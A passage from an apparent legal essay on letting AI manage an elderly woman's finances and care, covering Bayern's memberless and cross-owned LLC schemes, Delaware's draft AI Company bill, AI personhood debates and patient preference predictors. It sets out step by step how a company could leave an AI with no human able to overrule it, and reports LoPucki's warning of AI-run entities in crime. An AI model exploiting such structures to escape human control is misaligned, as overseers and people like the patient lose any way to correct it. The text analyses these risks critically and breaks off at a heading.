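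1. The founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

If Ruth were the founder, she could put her $900,000 into the company and write into the operating agreement that it must pay for her care. Once she left the company, it would still have to obey the law, and the state could still try to dissolve it, but nobody inside it could overrule the AI. The company would also need a way to respond to lawsuits. If the care agency sued over an unpaid bill and nobody replied, the agency could win by default. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer for this.

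Matthew Scherer, who has criticised the technique in several articles, objects to the fourth step. He argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member left, because a company with no people would defeat the purpose of the LLC statutes even if their wording allowed it. The wording may not allow it in states that have adopted the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern's technique works in those states only if the operating agreement can override that rule.

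Bayern replies that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole too, but it is now routine. He also rejects the objection that an agreement to follow software is too vague to enforce, arguing that courts enforce much vaguer contracts. He adds that one willing state would be enough, because other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs.

His second technique avoids the problem of the missing member by using two companies that own each other:

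1. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
2. The founder gives each one an operating agreement that hands its decisions to the software.
3. A becomes a member of B, and B becomes a member of A.
4. The founder leaves both.

Each company now has a member, but no human is a member of either. Corporation law usually prevents a corporation from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. Bayern points out that typical LLC statutes have no such rule, and that neither company would need to vote anyway because the operating agreement already settles everything.

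The second technique fits the wording of the statutes better than the first. But neither appears to have come before a court, and judges sometimes disregard arrangements that exist only to satisfy a formal requirement. Bayern thinks courts would find the second technique extremely hard to police.

He also describes a more ordinary way to reach the same result, which a careless lawyer could create by accident. The company keeps its human members, but the operating agreement requires so many of them to approve any change that the software's decisions stand by default. Suppose Ruth and four friends are members and must all agree to overrule the AI. If Ruth loses capacity and her financial agent doesn't have the power to consent for her, the AI is effectively beyond control.

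#### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepts that companies like these are legally possible but thinks they are dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that they would do best in crime and terrorism, because the threat of prison does not deter software. A company's legal identity would let the software trade and build up wealth without revealing that no human was in charge. Governments would struggle to respond, since they often do not know who controls the companies they register. If one government imposed limits, the company could move to another that wanted its fees. LoPucki writes that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises.

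Bayern puts off discussing the benefits and dangers of such companies. He argues that fear of them would not give a court legal grounds to stop a company that complies with the statute, and that judges would have trouble drawing a line between forbidden and acceptable uses of software. If legislatures dislike the result, they can change the law. His argument is a fair response to the claim that the companies are invalid, but it does not address LoPucki's doubt that governments competing for company fees would act in time.

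Some evidence supports that doubt. RSE Magazine's *Delaware : vers des entreprises intégralement gérées par les IA ?* reports that company fees bring Delaware nearly $2 billion a year, about a third of its budget. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who has urged governors who want more revenue to let people incorporate using an AI agent, because "first to market makes a killing."

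Ruth has a more ordinary reason to avoid a company with no members. After the fourth step she would own no part of it, and neither she nor anyone else could dismiss the AI. When she died, the company would have no owner to receive the remaining money.

### Delaware's draft bill

Delaware's proposal would create a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* traces the idea to a 2023 paper in *Science*, which argued that existing laws in several states don't clearly stop an AI from running a company. John Nay, who co-wrote that paper, now runs Norm Ai, a legal-technology company that has worked with the state on the proposal.

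The state's AI Commission started the work, and by late 2025 one of its subcommittees was preparing a framework for a "sandbox," a supervised trial in which a state can waive some of its rules for approved businesses. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) also mentions a separate group that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez formed to study how the sandbox might work. The resulting draft, dated 2 June 2026, is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

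#### The owner and the AI manager

An AIC would have exactly one member, which could be an individual or one of several types of Delaware entity, including a corporation, an LLC and a statutory trust, but not another AIC. The member would appoint an AI agent as manager to run the business without routine human supervision. If the company lost its manager, the member would have to run it and appoint another AI within 30 days.

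The AI would have to document every action it took in a signed log. The draft does not require the AI to record its reasons, and it is unclear whether a decision to do nothing counts as an action. If the AI never replied to the health-care agent's request to move Ruth to the better-staffed home, the log might contain no entry about it.

Another rule in the draft would help Ruth more. It presumes that the AI and the company know any fact the AI holds or can derive from its abilities and training, and that the AI intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. If the nursing home had reported Ruth's falls to the AI, the company would find it hard to deny knowing about them.

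#### Required capital

The member would have to put in enough cash, or investments almost as safe and easy to sell, to make the company "adequately capitalized." The company would have to be able to stay in business and pay its debts on time, with enough capital for the work it does. Its total assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it would have to hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash.

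The member must also top up the company's capital whenever it falls below the required minimum, and the company's creditors can enforce that obligation. Ordinary LLCs generally have no minimum capital, so the draft is stricter than existing law in this respect.

A promise of lifelong care would count as a liability, because contingent liabilities are included. Suppose an AIC took Ruth's $900,000 and her pension of $30,000 a year, and promised to pay her nursing home fees of $130,000 a year until she died. If it expected her to live for ten years, the promise would cost $1 million beyond the pension, ignoring investment returns and price rises. The member would have to add more than $100,000 on top of the minimum amount. If it expected her to live for eight years, the promise would cost $800,000, and the member might need to add little or nothing. The draft doesn't prescribe a method for making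 this estimate, although the member would benefit from a low one.

#### What the member is liable for

Owning the company would not by itself make the member liable for the company's debts. If the company was adequately capitalized when the AI made its mistake, an injured person also could not sue the member on the theory that the company was merely the member's agent or instrument.

The member is liable, however, if it used the company for fraud or for a willful violation of law. The draft's definition of a willful violation includes conduct that the member should have known was of a prohibited kind. The member is also liable if it let the company do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. Press summaries tend to leave out this last exception, but it could matter to Ruth. If a company whose stated purpose was paying household bills began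 to invest her savings, she could have a claim against its member.

#### What customers must be told

Under the draft, before dealing with a customer or other business partner, the company must disclose the name and contact details of the business behind it. It must also explain that liability shields apply, that Delaware does not endorse the service, that the test is temporary, and when it should end. Anyone who then goes ahead agrees to bring disputes only in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which would be inconvenient for a woman in a nursing home in another state. The required disclosures do not expressly mention that an AI is in charge, but the company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it.

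Outsiders would learn less about the tests, because records that participants submit to the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom-of-information law. Ruth's lawyer, for example, could not use that law to find out how often an AIC had failed its other customers. Participants would have to keep their own records for only two years after leaving the sandbox.

#### Whether Ruth could use an AIC at all

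The sandbox rules are narrower than the general rules for AICs, which allow individual members. An applicant must be an entity organised in Delaware, cannot be an individual, and must become the AIC's only member. Ruth therefore couldn't own an AIC during the trial.

She might not be able to become a customer either. Participants may test an AIC only with a counterparty, which the draft defines as an "entity," a term that includes trusts but excludes individuals. Read literally, this would prevent an AIC from signing a care contract with Ruth herself, but not with her trust. The drafters may not have intended this, since they apply consumer-protection law to the tests, and members of the AI Commission's subcommittee have named healthcare and education as fields they want to include. A lawyer advising Ruth should still check whether the final text fixes it.

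#### Whether the banking ban covers trusts

The draft allows an AIC any lawful purpose except "the business of banking," a term it defines by reference to section 126 of Delaware's corporation law, which concerns issuing notes to circulate as money and taking deposits. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exception more broadly, as covering financial services. Managing property as a trustee is neither issuing notes nor taking deposits, but an AIC that accepted Ruth's savings and promised to return them on demand might be taking deposits.

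Other rules would still make it hard for an AIC to act as her trustee. It could not use the word "trust" in its name, and it would normally need a trust company's charter or licence. The sandbox committee could waive a Delaware licensing rule only if the agency that enforces it agreed, and the committee could not waive other states' rules or federal law. An AIC might more easily serve as the director in a directed trust.

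#### A 24-month test and a lifelong promise

Each test would have to finish within 24 months of the company's registration. The sandbox would last 30 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it. If Ruth signed up at 79 and lived to 91, the test would cover at most two of those twelve years.

The draft requires an applicant to describe any obligations that will continue after the test and explain how it would meet them without the sandbox. When the test ends, the participant must keep performing its ongoing duties or arrange for someone else to do so. A promise of lifelong care could therefore outlast the test, and the business that owned the AIC would have to make sure someone kept it.

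Ruth could not count on keeping the AI. Every applicant must swear that it can shut down its AI agent when the test ends, or earlier if the state suspends it. Her care might then pass to a stranger when she could no longer explain her wishes. The draft does not require a participant to name a successor in advance or set aside money for one. It also does not specify what happens to AICs that still exist when the Act expires. A one-off service, such as sorting through her insurance claims, would suit a 24-month test much better.

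### The dispute over the bill

On 26 October 2026 Representative James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, asked Delaware to provide, by 9 November, all its documents on the proposal. Comer wrote that he was concerned AICs could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless conduct. Governor Matt Meyer questioned the timing of the request, days before an election, without addressing its substance. He said the state would wait for the politics to calm down, Delaware Public Media reported.

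Comer also asked about private influence on the bill. Norm Ai (2026) says it leads the partnership developing the framework for industry. The state paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that a lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the text. The firm replied that practising lawyers have always helped to write the state's company statutes. That is true, but it doesn't show whether this liability shield is a good idea.

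Several law professors are skeptical of Delaware's approach to AI-run companies. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia complains that the state has no overall plan for handling the harm these companies might cause, and that nobody yet knows which businesses it would admit. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania sees "a solution in search of a problem." Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an overly generous liability shield with no convincing reason for it. Delaware legislator Frank Burns thinks the shield would encourage businesses to use riskier models.

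Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. She and Nay had made a longer case in a commentary for Fortune. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) presents the company as a way to make AI accountable. They argue that autonomous software will do business whether or not the law recognises it, and that a legal identity gives injured people a specific entity to bring claims against.

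This argument works best against the kind of company Bayern describes, where no owner remains. It is less persuasive when a business like Ruth's operator runs the AI directly, because she already has someone definite to sue. An AIC would give her a company with required capital and a log, but it would limit her claims against the business behind it. The critics also overstate the change somewhat, since the owners of ordinary LLCs already have limited liability. The draft adds specific protection against claims that the owner is responsible for the AI as the owner's agent or instrument. Ruth would most want to bring those claims if the company ran out of money.

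The proposal has not become law. Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that it was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. In *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), published on 30 November, Fasken expected it to wait until the legislature returned in January 2027.

### Laws that keep humans in charge

An Argentine bill on automated companies would keep a human administrator. Under such a rule, Ruth's representative could question a named person about a decision. Delaware's draft provides for a "member representative," who must be an individual, but that person acts for the owner and has no stated duty to supervise the AI.

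Idaho, North Dakota and Utah, by contrast, enacted laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) puts the number of American states with an explicit prohibition at four or more. These laws stop an AI from owning Ruth's money itself, but they do not clearly stop a company from owning the money and following the AI's instructions, because the company is the legal person.

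An Ohio proposal, House Bill 469, would close that gap. As introduced in 2025, it would bar AI systems from becoming legal persons and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration also calls for a ban on AI personhood, but it is a political statement with no legal force.

A state's ban would not necessarily keep out a company formed in another state. If Delaware passed its bill and Ruth lived in Idaho, Idaho's courts would probably look to Delaware law on how the company governs itself. Idaho could still regulate the services the company provided to Ruth, including any that needed a licence.

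#### The case in *The Rights Monster*

The most developed recent argument for human control comes from Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute. They distinguish two kinds of legal personhood. Humans have "natural" personhood because of what they are, while companies have "juristic" personhood because granting it is useful.

Hoel and Aguirre reject natural personhood for AI because they think it requires a single, lasting consciousness that can feel pleasure and pain. They think current AI systems probably aren't conscious, and that any consciousness these systems had would not be of this kind. This part of the argument hardly affects Ruth, since her company would not need a conscious manager.

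Their objection to juristic personhood is more relevant here. They argue that giving AI almost any rights, including those of a company run only by machines, would lead to further rights and eventually take power away from humans. They cite Delaware's proposal as an example because it would in practice give an AI agent the rights of a corporation. They recommend that AI systems be registered and controlled by natural persons. They also want courts to be able to read an AI's decisions, so that nobody can use the AI to escape liability.

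The prediction about further rights is hard to assess, but the history recounted in the paper gives some reason to doubt it. The paper traces juristic personhood to a papal commentary of about 1250, which treated monasteries as legal persons but gave them different rights from human beings. Companies have held similarly limited rights for centuries without gaining the vote. Hoel and Aguirre could fairly reply that people ran all those monasteries and companies, so the history does not show what would happen if machines were in charge.

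Salib and Goldstein take the opposite view in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They use game theory to argue that, under current law, humans and powerful AI systems with conflicting goals would each have reason to disable the other first. Giving AI systems some of the private-law rights that corporations have could make peaceful dealing more attractive to both sides. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* argues that AI can have rights while humans keep the power to switch it off.

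Ruth would benefit from a named person with the power to stop the AI and a readable explanation of each decision, whether or not the fear of ever-expanding rights is justified. Delaware's draft only partly meets these needs. It requires registration and a log, and it lets the owner replace the AI or close the company. But the log doesn't have to include explanations, and the owner could be a company with no interest in Ruth.

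### Whom the company would serve

The people who manage a company normally owe loyalty to the company and its owners. A customer is entitled to what the contract promises and to the protection of general law. If an AIC promised Ruth "suitable" nursing care for a fixed price, the home that costs $130,000 a year and the one that costs $170,000 might both qualify. The AI would save the company $40,000 a year by choosing the cheaper one, and from the owner's point of view it would be doing its job well.

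Delaware's draft follows the usual pattern. The member owes duties of loyalty and care to the AIC. The AI is an agent of the AIC and must follow the operating agreement and the Act. The draft gives neither the member nor the AI a fiduciary duty to a customer.

A bank that serves as trustee is in a similar position, because its directors owe their duties to the bank. The beneficiary is protected because the bank itself has accepted a trustee's duties towards her, and its directors would harm the bank by making it breach those duties. Ruth could ask an AI-run company to accept the same duties. Alternatively, she or her trust could own the company.

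| | Ruth owns the company | Her trust owns the company | She has only a care contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interests the manager serves | Ruth's, as owner | The trustee's, as owner; the trustee must act for Ruth | The outside owner's |
| Who can inspect all the records and replace the AI | Ruth, or someone with authority to act for her | The trustee | The outside owner |
| If a court appoints a guardian for Ruth | An AIC would dissolve under Delaware's draft | The company continues | The company continues, and the guardian can enforce the contract |
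| Available in Delaware's sandbox as drafted? | No | Only through a Delaware entity, such as an LLC that the trustee owns | Only if an entity, such as her trust, signs |

#### Ruth as the owner

While Ruth has capacity, ownership gives her the most control, because she can read every record and dismiss the AI. But under Delaware's draft, an individual stops being a member if a court appoints a guardian or conservator for them, or finds that they cannot perform a member's duties. An AIC with no member dissolves, so if Ruth is the only member, the company would begin to close when she most needs it.

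Ruth would not lose her membership if she lost capacity without a court case, so a good power of attorney would reduce the risk of dissolution. A relative or a hospital could still trigger it by applying for guardianship, perhaps without knowing the company existed. An ordinary LLC might avoid this if its operating agreement named someone to take over her membership. She would need to arrange that while she still had capacity.

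#### Her trust as the owner

If a trustee owns the company for Ruth, her loss of capacity need not affect the company. The trustee must use the owner's powers for her benefit. Delaware's draft does not include an ordinary living trust among the types of member it allows, so during the trial the trustee would have to form a Delaware LLC to own the AIC. Ruth would pay to maintain a trust and two companies, including a $1,000 annual tax on the AIC.

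The trustee must also supervise the company. In *Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co*, the English case on the standard expected of professional trustees, the trust owned almost all of a company that lost money on a speculative property development. The trustee was liable because it had not obtained enough information about the company's business to protect the trust. Some trust documents now contain "anti-Bartlett" clauses, which free the trustee from supervising companies the trust owns. Ruth's lawyer should leave such a clause out, because the trustee is the only person with both a duty to her and the power to replace the AI.

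#### A care contract

If Ruth has only a contract with the company, she has no vote and no right as an owner to see its records, so her protection depends on the contract's wording. The contract should make the company her fiduciary for the decisions it takes, ban it from profiting from cheaper care, and let a named person inspect the log and end the agreement. She would also need someone to enforce the contract once she could no longer do so herself.

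A contract with a company that somebody else owns has one advantage over owning the company. If the AI wastes $200,000, the contract gives Ruth a claim to money that isn't already hers, at least while that company can pay. If Ruth or her trust owns the company, a successful claim against it would pay her out of her own money, and she would need a claim against the operator or another outside business to recover anyone else's.

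Ruth could try to get both by having her trust own the company and making the operator sign a separate contract accepting liability for the AI. A directed trust with the operator as a fiduciary gives her much the same protection more simply. Unless she has another reason to want a company, such as employing her carers through it, adding one would mostly give her more to pay for and supervise.

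## Giving an AI authority over medical and care decisions

An AI could control all of Ruth's money through a trust or company but have no power to consent to an operation for her. If she loses capacity, medical decisions pass to a surrogate, the legal term for anyone who may make health-care decisions for a patient who cannot. The surrogate could be the health-care agent she appointed, a guardian, or a relative or friend whom state law authorises by default.

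### Who can be a health-care agent

The law generally lets a company manage money under a power of attorney but requires a health-care agent to be a human being. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for financial powers, lets any "person" serve as agent, and that term includes companies. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, the equivalent model law for medical decisions, requires agents and default surrogates to be "individuals," which it defines as adults or emancipated minors.

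The Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, keeps this definition. Oklahoma Statutes' *Definitions* (2023) also requires an individual. Nebraska's statute, as reproduced on the legal database CounselStack, uses "natural person," the legal term for a human being. These definitions exclude an AI, but they also exclude banks, care agencies and Ruth's operator.

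Delaware's draft bill on AI-run companies would create a new legal form, the Artificial Intelligence Company. That would not by itself let such a company serve as Ruth's health-care agent, because the Delaware General Assembly's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* defines an agent as an individual, and the company is not one. The Act became law on 30 September 2024, as Cape Gazette's *Five Things to Know About the New Law* (2025) reports.

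England's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes the same distinction in a single section. Ruth could appoint a trust corporation, a company that qualifies under official rules to act as a trustee, under a lasting power of attorney that covers only property. For health and welfare, she must appoint an adult human being.

Ruth could appoint someone who works for the operator as her agent and expect that person to follow the AI. The model Act would not clearly prevent this. It bars a nursing home's owners, staff and contractors from being a resident's agent, unless they are her family or partner, because residents depend so heavily on the home. It has no similar rule for the company that manages a patient's money, but the conflict of interest is much the same. Ruth would be safer with an agent whom the operator does not pay.

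#### How far the agent's authority reaches

The human-only rule also covers the choice of home care. Under the model Act, a health-care decision includes choosing or dismissing a health-care professional or institution. The drafters count home health agencies as institutions, and personal care at home as health care. If Ruth lacks capacity and the operator wants a cheaper home-care agency, the operator can direct the trustee to stop paying the current agency, but only her surrogate can choose a replacement. An AI that controls the money could still put a lot of pressure on the surrogate. Ruth's trust should therefore require the trustee to pay for the care her agent chooses, within a set budget.

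The agent needs specific written permission for some decisions. In Utah, these include nursing-home placements meant to last more than 100 days if the patient is not terminally ill, objects, or has a reasonable alternative. Read literally, the statute requires permission when any one of these conditions is met. The Uniform Law Commission's comments on the same wording describe a narrower rule, about placements over the patient's objection. Ruth can avoid the problem by giving permission in her directive, the document that holds her instructions and appoints her agent.

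An AI also cannot decide when the agent's authority begins. A physician, psychologist or other professional listed in state law must examine Ruth and find that she cannot make the decision at hand. The professional may be able to examine her by video, but cannot simply rely on someone else's examination. An AI that noticed Ruth losing track of conversations could alert her doctor, but the doctor would still have to examine her.

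### Whether a corporate guardian offers another route

The model Act defines a guardian as a "person" whom a court appoints, and "person" includes businesses, non-profits and government agencies. So a company can make health-care decisions as a guardian if the state's guardianship law allows corporate guardians and the court grants that power. Under the Act, Ruth can nominate "a person" as her preferred guardian, but her nominee for default surrogate must be "an individual". The drafters expect that courts will usually appoint her nominee for guardian unless there is a reason to choose someone else.

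Ruth could use this rule to nominate the operator. If a court appointed the operator, its AI could prepare each medical decision and its staff could approve it. This is the closest existing route to giving an AI authority over treatment, because the legal decision-maker would be a company rather than a human. There is no public record of a court approving a guardian that leaves medical decisions to software.

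This route is unattractive for several reasons. Guardianship is still a last resort, and nominating a guardian does not count as consenting to guardianship. If Ruth already has a human agent who is doing the job, the court has little reason to appoint a guardian. The judge could also reject the operator because it earns fees from her trust, or require a named employee to make the medical decisions personally.

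In Utah, the decisions of Ruth's health-care agent would prevail over a guardian's unless a court ordered otherwise, and the guardian would need an express court order to override Ruth's directive. The model Act's drafters suggest avoiding conflict between the two by also nominating the agent as guardian.

England closes this route completely. A deputy with powers over personal welfare must be an individual, and only property deputies can be trust corporations.

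### What an AI can do under these laws

The AI's most clearly lawful job is to help Ruth make her own decisions for longer. Under the model Act, a person can have capacity even if they need "technological assistance" to communicate a decision. In England, nobody may treat Ruth as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed, including explanations in simple language or with visual aids. An AI could explain a proposed operation as often as she needs, when she is most alert. That repetition would also make it easy for the AI to steer her, so her doctor should still ask her to describe the choice in her own words.

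An AI can also keep a record of what Ruth wants, and this record has more legal weight than she might expect. Under the model Act, a health-care instruction can be oral, needs no signature or witness, and revokes an earlier instruction where the two conflict. If Ruth tells the AI one evening that she would never want a machine to breathe for her, someone could later argue that this remark overrides the box she ticked in her lawyer's office. The operator would have to keep the full conversation, because a one-line summary could make a passing mood look like an instruction.

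Finally, the AI can advise Ruth's agent. The Act lets an instruction cover how a decision "will be made and communicated" and whom the agent should consult, so Ruth could require her agent to read the AI's answer before deciding.

It is less clear whether Ruth could require her agent to obey the AI. An agent must follow the patient's directions. Under the Act's model form, this applies even if the agent thinks something else would be better for the patient, unless she has allowed some flexibility. On this reading, "do what the AI decides" is a direction like any other. But the agent also has a fiduciary duty to use reasonable care, and the Act reserves the role for an individual. A person who only passes on a program's answer is arguably not making a decision. A court could easily treat the clause as a disguised appointment of the AI, so Ruth should ask her agent only to consult it.

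### Whether to ventilate Ruth

Suppose that several years later Ruth has advanced dementia. She rarely speaks and no longer recognises her visitors. She develops pneumonia, antibiotics alone are not working, and her doctors ask whether to put her on a ventilator, a machine that would breathe for her through a tube in her windpipe. It might keep her alive until the infection clears. She would probably need sedation, she might never breathe without the ventilator again, and her dementia would be no better afterwards.

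The decision would be simpler if Ruth could speak for herself. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that doctors ultimately do what competent patients want, provided it makes medical sense. Because Ruth can't say what she wants, the law has to provide a substitute for her answer.

#### Substituted judgment

Under the model Act, Ruth's agent must first try to decide as she would have, using her directive and any other goals, preferences and wishes the agent knows or can reasonably find out.

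The Act's model form shows how much the wording matters. One option is to refuse life-sustaining treatment if the patient has an incurable condition that will soon cause death. Another is to refuse it if she will not recover from a condition that stops her from communicating with people she cares about, looking after herself, and recognising family and friends. If Ruth ticked the second option, her agent should refuse the ventilator. If she ticked only the first, it is unclear whether the agent should refuse, because dementia is incurable but the immediate threat is pneumonia, which she might survive.

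The agent would then need other evidence. Perhaps Ruth sat with a friend who died on a ventilator and later wrote a letter saying what she thought of it. An AI with access to twenty years of her letters could find that one in seconds, but a professional agent who met her at 78 might never know it existed.

#### Best interests

If nobody can find out what Ruth would have wanted, the agent must decide in her best interest. The model Act requires the agent to give primary consideration to what she is communicating now, with or without words, and also to consider her values and the treatment's risks and benefits. If Ruth pulls off her oxygen mask and becomes frightened when nurses hold her still, that counts against a treatment that needs a tube and sedation. If she still smiles when somebody plays music, her agent may give more weight to keeping her alive.

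A model given only Ruth's old letters doesn't have this evidence. Someone has to be at her bedside, or at least speak to the nurse who is. The evidence may conflict with what she wrote years earlier, so her mandate should state in advance how much weight to give each.

English law applies a best-interests test from the start, but the test includes the patient's own views. The decision-maker must consider Ruth's past and present wishes, the beliefs that would have influenced her decision, and any relevant statement she wrote when she had capacity. They must also consult the people caring for her and anyone she named, where practicable. Her likely choice is strong evidence, but it does not settle the question as it would under the American rule.

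Suppose Ruth had written "keep me alive whatever happens." An American agent should ask for the ventilator, although her doctors could refuse if using it would breach accepted medical standards. An English decision-maker could more easily conclude that the treatment would hurt her for too little benefit.

In England, Ruth's attorney can refuse a ventilator for her only if her lasting power of attorney expressly covers life-sustaining treatment, and a deputy cannot refuse one at all.

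### How well people predict what a patient would choose

Researchers test substituted judgment by describing imagined illnesses to patients who still have decision-making capacity and asking which treatments they would want. They separately ask each patient's surrogate to predict the patient's answers, then count how often the predictions match.

*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict which treatments patients would want, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would assign, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

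A written directive may not help a surrogate predict a patient's wishes much more accurately. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) reports a randomised trial with 401 older patients and the surrogates they had chosen. Some surrogates predicted the patient's wishes without a directive. Others first read one that the patient had completed, and some of these also discussed it with the patient. Neither reading the directive nor discussing it made the predictions significantly more accurate.

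These studies are old, but the criticism is still made. Medical Futility Blog's *Robot Surrogates* (2026), which announces a conference talk on AI surrogates, says human surrogates are poor at choosing what patients would have chosen. It adds that a hospital committee, a single physician or a public guardian is likely to do worse, because they don't know the patient. Ruth might have this problem if her agent dies or resigns and she has named nobody else.

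A match rate of 68 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. If 70 percent of patients in a study would refuse ventilation if they had advanced dementia, someone who always predicted refusal would be right 70 percent of the time without knowing anything about them. Any AI predictor should have to beat both this simple guess and the human surrogates.

### Predicting Ruth's choice with AI

The first proposals for a patient preference predictor were statistical. Researchers would survey many people about their treatment preferences and use how the answers varied with age, sex and other characteristics to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Ruth's agent could use such a predictor to learn what most women of her age and background choose, but the prediction would be the same for a woman of that age and background who held the opposite opinion to Ruth's.

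Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). In Ruth's case, it could work like this:

1. While she has capacity, Ruth agrees to the project and chooses the material, such as emails, social media posts, records of past treatment decisions and answers to questions about imagined illnesses.
2. Developers take a general language model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on Ruth's material so that its answers become more like hers.
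3. When she can no longer decide, her agent or doctor describes her condition, the treatment options and the likely outcomes to the model.
4. The model predicts which option she would choose.
5. Her agent weighs the prediction against everything else they know and makes the decision.

In the second step, a model can learn Ruth's favourite expressions without learning what she thinks about ventilators. A wrong answer would then be hard to spot because it would sound like her, and her agent might trust it more than a table of statistics for the same reason. Evidence also suggests that fine-tuned models may support both sides of the same question. Her agent should ask whether Ruth would want the ventilator, then ask in a fresh session whether she would refuse it, and disregard the model if it says yes to both.

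#### What the tests found

Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design built an AI agent that people can train to express their end-of-life wishes. According to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, they had in mind the growing number of people who may reach the end of life with no relative or trusted friend to speak for them. In four workshops, 15 participants first used the system alone and then discussed it as a group. The participants and the system agreed on more than 80 percent of decisions about resuscitation.

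The result is encouraging but is weak evidence of accuracy in general. If each participant counts as one observation, a score of 80 percent among 15 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55 to 93 percent. The participants had also only just told the system about themselves, whereas Ruth's model might have to predict her wishes from conversations held ten years earlier. The figure therefore does not show that the system is better than the surrogates who scored 68 percent on different questions with different patients.

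The participants disagreed about the system's purpose. Some wanted a tool to support human decisions, and others imagined a proxy with a lot of independence. A personal advocate, which would learn someone's preferences and speak for them in care-planning conversations, fell between the two. Under American law, Ruth could have the tool or the advocate now, as long as a human agent made the final decision.

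*Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, describes a study in which a physician, an ethicist and a medical student gave five chatbots three ethical scenarios, about robotic surgery, withdrawing care, and using a chatbot as a medical surrogate. The researchers found the chatbots valuable but still incapable of making independent ethical decisions. Three scenarios are too few to establish a general limit, and the finding applies only to the versions they tested. The study also did not measure whether a chatbot could predict a particular patient's choice, which is a different skill from reasoning well about ethics. Ruth's AI would need both skills, because it would have to notice when it had too little evidence about her to predict her choice.

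#### What accuracy on hypothetical questions leaves out

A score on imagined illnesses measures how well a prediction matches what a person says in advance. A healthy woman of 78 may say she would hate living in a nursing home, then be fairly content in one at 84. A model that correctly predicted her answer would be wrong about how she felt once she lived there. Researchers cannot directly check predictions for the patients who most need a surrogate, because those patients can no longer answer.

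An average score also doesn't show which patients a model gets wrong. Suppose that 80 out of 100 patients with advanced dementia would refuse ventilation and 20 would want it. A model that always predicts refusal is 80 percent accurate, but it is wrong about all 20 patients who want ventilation. Those errors are also harder to correct. If doctors ventilate Ruth against her wishes, she may suffer, but her agent can usually ask them to stop, whereas nobody can reverse a decision that wrongly let her die.

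The people in such tests are unlikely to be typical of those who would rely on the system, because they have been recruited and can use a computer and answer questions. A man who arrives at hospital alone, with no emails and no medical history, would get a prediction based mostly on data about other people. Even an accurate prediction might not improve the final decision, since an agent could ignore it. An agent could also accept a bad prediction because a computer produced it. A test would therefore have to compare agents' decisions with and without the system.

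### Chatbots as health-care agents

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, considers giving chatbots authority to make medical decisions when a person loses capacity. It calls these chatbots roboagents and describes two possible models, a personal AI companion and a chatbot that has not been trained on the patient's values and preferences. The essay raises concerns about autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and physicians' well-being, and calls for legal clarity and ethical guidance.

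A companion that had talked to Ruth for years could at least attempt substituted judgment. A chatbot that knew nothing about her could only apply general ideas about what is good for patients, unless her doctors gave it her directive. Its decisions might still be consistent and unaffected by family quarrels, but Ruth would be choosing somebody else's values, probably without knowing whose they were.

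#### Consent

Consent is difficult under both models because software changes. To appoint a human agent under the model Act, Ruth has to recognise who that person is and understand the general nature of their relationship. If the operator replaces the AI model behind her companion every few months, the companion that decides about her ventilator may have nothing in common with the one she appointed except its name. She could agree in advance to any future version, but she would then be trusting the operator more than the AI.

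#### Bias

A model trained on general writing may reproduce the view that life with dementia or a disability is hardly worth living, and its errors would then lean consistently towards refusing treatment. American law already guards against this view in one situation. If a patient with a long-term disability routinely uses a ventilator or a feeding tube without objecting, the model Act lets an agent withdraw it only under specific conditions. A roboagent would need similar limits, and testers would have to check for the bias separately in each group of patients.

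#### Families and physicians

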